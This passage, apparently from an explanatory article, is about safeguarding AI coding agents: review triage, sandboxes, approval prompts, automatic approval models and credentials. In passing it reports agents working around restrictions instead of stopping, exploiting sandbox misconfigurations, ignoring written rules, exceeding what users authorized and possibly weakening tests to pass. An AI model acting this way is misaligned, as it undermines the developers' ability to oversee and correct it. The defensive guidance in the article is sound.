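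In the survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half reported that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, have much better data. Their study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

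According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary, an earlier version of the study found that firms wrote about 30% more lines of code after adopting agents but didn't complete significantly more tasks. One junior engineer told the economists that only one senior engineer could approve changes on their project and had time to look about once a week.

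According to the same summary, reviewers asked for nearly twice as many corrections per pull request, although the pull requests hadn't grown. If that's right, poor drafts are part of the problem, and adding reviewers won't solve it. Some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would raise the number of corrections even if the code was no worse.

The most practical reply to the objection is therefore to have the junior do more of the work before the senior sees the change. The junior can split it into small pieces, explain in their own words what it is for, list what they tested and say what they are unsure about. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave agents small tasks for a similar reason. If this preparation halves the senior's time per change, 36 changes take 9 hours instead of 18. The junior also gets practice at explaining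 code, which may help them understand it.

One interview participant made the more radical proposal that people take full responsibility for the tests and never look at the code, which agents could regenerate whenever the requirements changed. This could work for something like a currency converter, where a person can say exactly what the right answers are. It's much less promising for the clinic's website, because the test for cancelled appointments would be missing for the same reason as the code.

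Other teams use AI for part of the reading. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests so that a person can spend time on the ones that need it. In the survey, 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written. Automatic reviewers can save time on routine faults, but they also lack the information about the accountant.

### Choosing what a person must read

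If people can't read every change properly, they have to choose. A simple calculation helps. Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *a* the share of those faults that automatic checks catch, *r* the share of the remaining faults that a reviewer catches, and *L* the cost of a fault that reaches users. On average, a review then saves

*f* × (1 − *a*) × *r* × *L*.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose 3% of changes are faulty and automatic checks catch 70% of those. Then 0.9% of all changes are faulty and slip through. If a reviewer catches 60% of these, the review prevents a fault in 0.54% of cases. Suppose also that half an hour of a senior's time costs $50:

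| Cost of a fault that reaches users | What a review saves on average | What is left after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $1 | −$49 |
| $9,300 | about $50 | about $0 |
| $500,000 | $2,700 | $2,650 |

Whether half an hour of review is worth paying for depends on how much a fault could cost. A crooked button on the contact page might cost $200, because somebody notices it and the junior fixes it in a couple of hours, so the review would be a waste of money. A leak of every patient's records might cost $500,000, which is far more than the review would.

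A small change can do more harm than a large one. The line that encrypted the clinic's database would have destroyed three months of bookings, while a thousand lines of new page design might at worst look ugly. So it's more useful to ask whether a change could expose private data, delete something the firm can't restore, move money, or alter who has access to what.

Automatic checks catch few mistakes in access rules, because a test can only enforce a rule that somebody thought of. If they caught 10% of such faults instead of 70%, a review would prevent a fault in 1.62% of cases and would pay for itself once a fault cost about $3,100. So it is worth having a person review changes to access rules even when the data is only moderately sensitive.

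The firm could also give every change a quick look. Suppose a 10-minute review catches 20% of the remaining faults and a 30-minute review catches 60%. In 6 hours, the seniors can glance at all 36 changes or read 12 of them properly. If every change is equally risky, both methods catch the same number of faults, because 36 × 20% equals 12 × 60%. Reading 12 properly is better if the seniors can pick out the risky ones, which they often can. A quick look may catch more than 20%, since some faults are obvious. But people get careless when they approve one thing after another. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers this kind of human approval broken, because people are "not terribly consistent".

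The junior and the agent shouldn't decide which changes need review, because whoever decides has to understand the risks. A senior can write a list once of the parts of the project that need it, such as those that deal with logins, payments, patient records and deployment. Suppose 9 of the 36 daily changes touch something on the list. The seniors can spend 40 minutes on each and still finish in 6 hours. The other 27 go ahead after the automatic checks. If their faults cost $200 each, skipping those reviews costs the firm about $29 a day in faults that review would have prevented.

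Counting reviews is a bad way to check whether review works, since a senior developer who approves everything within a minute will have the highest count. The memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, but adds that they have so far tended to rise along with the results that matter.

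A better check is for the seniors to read three unlisted changes a day, chosen at random, or about 180 in three months. If the illustrative figures are right, they should find about one fault that the automatic checks missed. That is far too few for a precise estimate, but if they find ten, the list is probably too short or the checks are much weaker than the firm believed.

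## Permissions, test environments and automatic checks

Code review can't stop an agent from deleting the clinic's database in the middle of a task, and many changes will go live without review. A team therefore needs safeguards that limit what an agent can do and automatically catch some of its mistakes.

### Telling an agent and stopping it

A developer can write "never change the live database" in the project's guidance file, which makes a deletion less likely but doesn't rule one out. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, the database will reject any delete command the agent sends.

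In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow such files. They took guidance files from 268 projects and used automatically generated scripts to check whether the agents' commits obeyed them. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents always followed 54.4%, sometimes followed 8.3% and never followed 37.3%.

These figures are rough because at least half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about three in ten of the scripts checked by hand didn't test their instruction correctly. But the split remained when Voria and colleagues counted only instructions with at least five relevant commits. So a team can probably find out which of its rules an agent ignores and enforce those another way.

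According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents break written rules because they overlook them, copy nearby code or hurry to finish the task. It proposes turning the rules into programs that check the agent's work. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes prompts as "advisory" and contrasts them with automatic code checkers, which reject code that breaks their rules.

Some rules can't be turned into automatic checks. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration of Hedwig, the instruction never to write to files under "config/prod/" becomes a block that the model can't override. The instruction to reuse existing helper functions for routine changes remains advice, presumably because a simple program can't judge whether the agent has followed it.

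A block on an action must also cover every other way to get the same result. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Sandboxes

The sandbox, if there is one, is the first limit on what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved websites. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

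Limits on an agent's internet access and on its file access depend on each other. An agent with free access to the internet could send out a password it found in the project, and one that could change any file on the computer might alter the settings that keep it off the internet.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent can still ruin the project's code. It also works only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a check of internal tests found no model breaking out of the company's sandbox, but did find models exploiting mistakes in its configuration.

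The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance, because a task that needs a new website or service will fail until someone allows it. But developers have to approve far fewer actions. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

### Why people wave approval prompts through

When an agent tries to act outside the sandbox, the harness can prompt the developer for approval. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

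A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers are probably more careful with a real database. Those low stakes don't as easily explain why refusals became less common later in the session.

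The prompts encourage this habit. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automatic reviewer rejected seven of the 720. If the reviewer was right every time, a person would have had to approve about 100 actions for every one worth refusing.

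Some people turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Other people approve a whole class of commands in advance, such as any that begin with "python". Because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, that rule allows almost everything.

### Letting another model approve

Claude Code's automatic mode, the default on most of its plans since August 2026, replaces most approval prompts with checks by a second model. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no approval. The second model quickly screens most other actions and reasons at more length only about those that look risky. It sees the user's messages and the requested actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. By default it blocks actions such as deployments to production. After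 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for actions that leave Codex's sandbox.

In Anthropic's experiment, automatic mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

The model did slightly worse on real cases. In March, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed an action, the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission. For instance, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite a project's history. The model wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions.

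Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases of this kind, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. Both companies sell the agents they are testing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production.

Sometimes neither a person nor a model can judge a command by reading it. Suppose the agent wants to run "make migrate", which starts a script that updates the database. The user has asked for exactly this, but the script also deletes three tables. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper to deal with such cases:

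1. Caper saves a copy of the sandbox and cuts off the network.
2. It runs the command and records which files change and what the command tries to send out.
3. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
4. Caper keeps the result or restores the saved copy.

In this example, the database file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the script it needed.

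On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with Claude Code's automatic mode and 6.9% with Caper in its place. Caper blocked only 2% of commands that were harmless but otherwise identical. On a broader set of tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with the automatic mode and 10.0% with Caper. The researchers designed the first set around the weakness Caper addresses. Both systems ran on a small OpenAI model, so the results may not match the automatic mode that Anthropic's customers use.

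Caper's model typically takes about three seconds to judge a command, about the same as without the record of effects. The sandbox adds about half a second when the command is allowed. Caper can't undo anything that has left the sandbox, so the network has to be off. That would make it much less useful for testing a command that needs a live email service.

### Credentials and separate systems

A narrow credential allows only the actions a task needs, and a short-lived one expires after perhaps an hour. Both restrictions limit what an agent can do with a key it finds in an old file, as one did at PocketOS. The online version of Claude Code goes further by keeping the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox and giving the agent a substitute. Before adding the real one, another program checks that the agent is changing only the permitted *branch* (a separate line of work in a project).

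An agent with a narrow credential can still make mistakes within its limits. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email to every patient. Someone also has to work out which permissions a task needs, and some services don't offer permissions that are narrow enough. If a key expires during a long task, the task can stop halfway.

Keeping the test and live systems separate protects against mix-ups, provided the agent has no credential for the live one. The clinic would need a second database with invented patients and an email account that delivers only to the developer. This costs a little money, and the test copy needs upkeep or it soon stops resembling the real site. Even a good copy may lack the oddities of real data, such as cancelled appointments that nobody has deleted.

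The two systems should preferably have separate cloud accounts. Li and colleagues point out that work in a shared account can fail because someone else has used up a shared quota, such as the number of processors the customer may rent. They want each agent to see and change only its own resources and those it has explicit permission to share. A separate account for testing gives a small firm much of that protection without new software.

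### Tests and security scans

When the agent opens a pull request, continuous integration runs the tests and often security scans. These scans look for risky patterns in the code, outside packages with known flaws, and passwords or keys left in files.

Tests and scans are easy to repeat and run the same way each time, but they find only the problems they were written to detect. Al Mamun and Uddin asked four open models for code without mentioning security, and 29.2% of the programs that worked failed a security test. In their own system, nobody changes the tests once the agent has started on the code. A junior developer can copy this by asking for the tests first, reading them, and then blocking the agent from editing them. This prevents the agent from weakening a test to make its code pass, though a mistaken test will still give misleading results.

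Scans also raise false alarms. A junior developer who ran the AI searches from Deng and colleagues' audit without its later checks would have to investigate roughly two or more reports for each exploitable flaw. That is worth doing before a launch, but might be too much work for every small change.

The quick scan that Lovable runs before publishing can miss a wrong access rule, so the junior developer should also log in as two different patients and check that neither can see the other's bookings.

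### How many bugs automatic reviewers catch

An automatic reviewer is a model that reads a pull request and comments on it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 1,000 old changes to public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A model released five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

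The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs they had found only after merging, which the original checks had missed. This is a strong argument for using such a reviewer.

Reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the project. Their scores were also up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues therefore advise teams to give the reviewer that knowledge.

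*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower results, with the best system finding only about a third of 174 known defects. The study used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave half of the systems only one attempt at each review, which probably explains much of the difference. About 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would think it was doing well.

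*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that people and AI reviewers tend to notice different things, so they can complement each other. But Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which comments from AI reviews diverted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

False alarms can do more harm when an agent acts on the review comments. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received GitHub Copilot's reviews of five pull requests with nothing wrong in them. Each model changed the code unnecessarily in 12 of 15 runs. This is a very small sample, but a junior developer should still check whether a comment is right before telling the agent to act on it.

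The evidence is less clear on how well a model reviews code written by the same kind of model. The changes in Yang and colleagues' test go back to 2015, so people must have written many of them. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested found most of the flaws in their own code when asked, but the researchers didn't test whether a different model would have found more. It seems likely that a different model would catch at least some of the flaws the first one missed, since the agents in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* differed in which tasks they solved securely.

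Pereira and colleagues advise against letting automatic reviewers decide what to merge. Their advice still seems right for risky changes, even with the newer scores, because the best reviewer misses more than a quarter of the bugs. Letting an automatic reviewer hold up a change until a person has answered its comment is much less risky.

### Gradual release, rollback and backups

Large websites often give a new version to a small share of visitors first and watch for errors. This limits the damage from unexpected faults, but it works best with a lot of traffic. Suppose the clinic gets 40 bookings a day and a fault ruins one in 50. If 5% of patients get the new version, they make two bookings a day, and the fault will take 25 days on average to appear, compared with a little over a day if everyone gets it.

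A small site is usually better off releasing to people who will report problems, such as the receptionists. Gradual release also can't contain a data leak, because one stranger can copy the whole list.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version of the program. It takes minutes if the team has kept that version ready, and it stops a fault from doing further harm. But it doesn't restore deleted bookings or recall emails. It can also fail if the new version has changed the database, because the old program may not work with the new structure. Developers avoid this problem by adding the new column first and removing the old one weeks later, which takes some extra work and temporarily clutters the database.

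Lost data has to be restored from a backup, which must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. If the backup runs every night, the clinic still loses a day of bookings when data is deleted in the evening. More frequent backups reduce this loss but take up more storage. Someone should also restore a backup to the test system every few months, because otherwise the team may not discover that its backups don't work until it needs them.

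### A set-up for a small service

Suppose the junior developer at the web firm is about to use an agent to put the clinic's reminder emails into production. A senior developer first spends perhaps a day setting up the sandbox, the test system and the backups. The agent gets credentials only for the test system. A separate deployment service holds the production credentials and releases only changes that have passed the automatic checks and received the required approval.

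| Step | Who approves it | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the project's code, run tests, use the test database | Nobody | The sandbox |
| Put a new version on the test system | Nobody | The agent's credential works only there |
| Install a new package or contact a new website | The junior | The sandbox blocks anything not on its list |
| Change the wording or layout of the email | The junior, after reading the change | The deployment service |
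| Return to the previous version when the database hasn't changed | The junior, at any hour | The deployment service keeps that version ready |
| Change which patients get an email or who can see their data | A senior | The project requires a senior's approval for these files |
| Change the database's structure, the automatic checks or these rules | A senior | The same requirement |
| Release the service for the first time, or delete live data | A senior | The agent and the junior have no live credential |
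| Delete a backup | A senior, from a separate account | No credential in the project works there |

The junior shouldn't have to answer many approval prompts. If the agent takes 200 actions and 7.2% of them leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's example, there will be about 14 prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need approval. The senior could allow the site that supplies the project's packages and the command that runs its tests, but not every command that starts with "python".

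The first release can send reminders only to the receptionists' own addresses, and the next only to one doctor's patients for a week. Since nobody can recall an email, the program should also have a fixed limit on how many it sends. The clinic has about 40 appointments a day, so the program could stop and alert the junior if it is about to send more than 60 reminders in a day. That would catch a fault that emails everyone twice.

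It wouldn't catch reminders sent to the few patients who have cancelled. Probably only the senior who reads the code that chooses the patients would. A junior who works alone has nobody to review that code. The cheapest solution may be to pay an experienced freelancer for a day to set up the safeguards, and then for an hour whenever a change needs a senior's approval.
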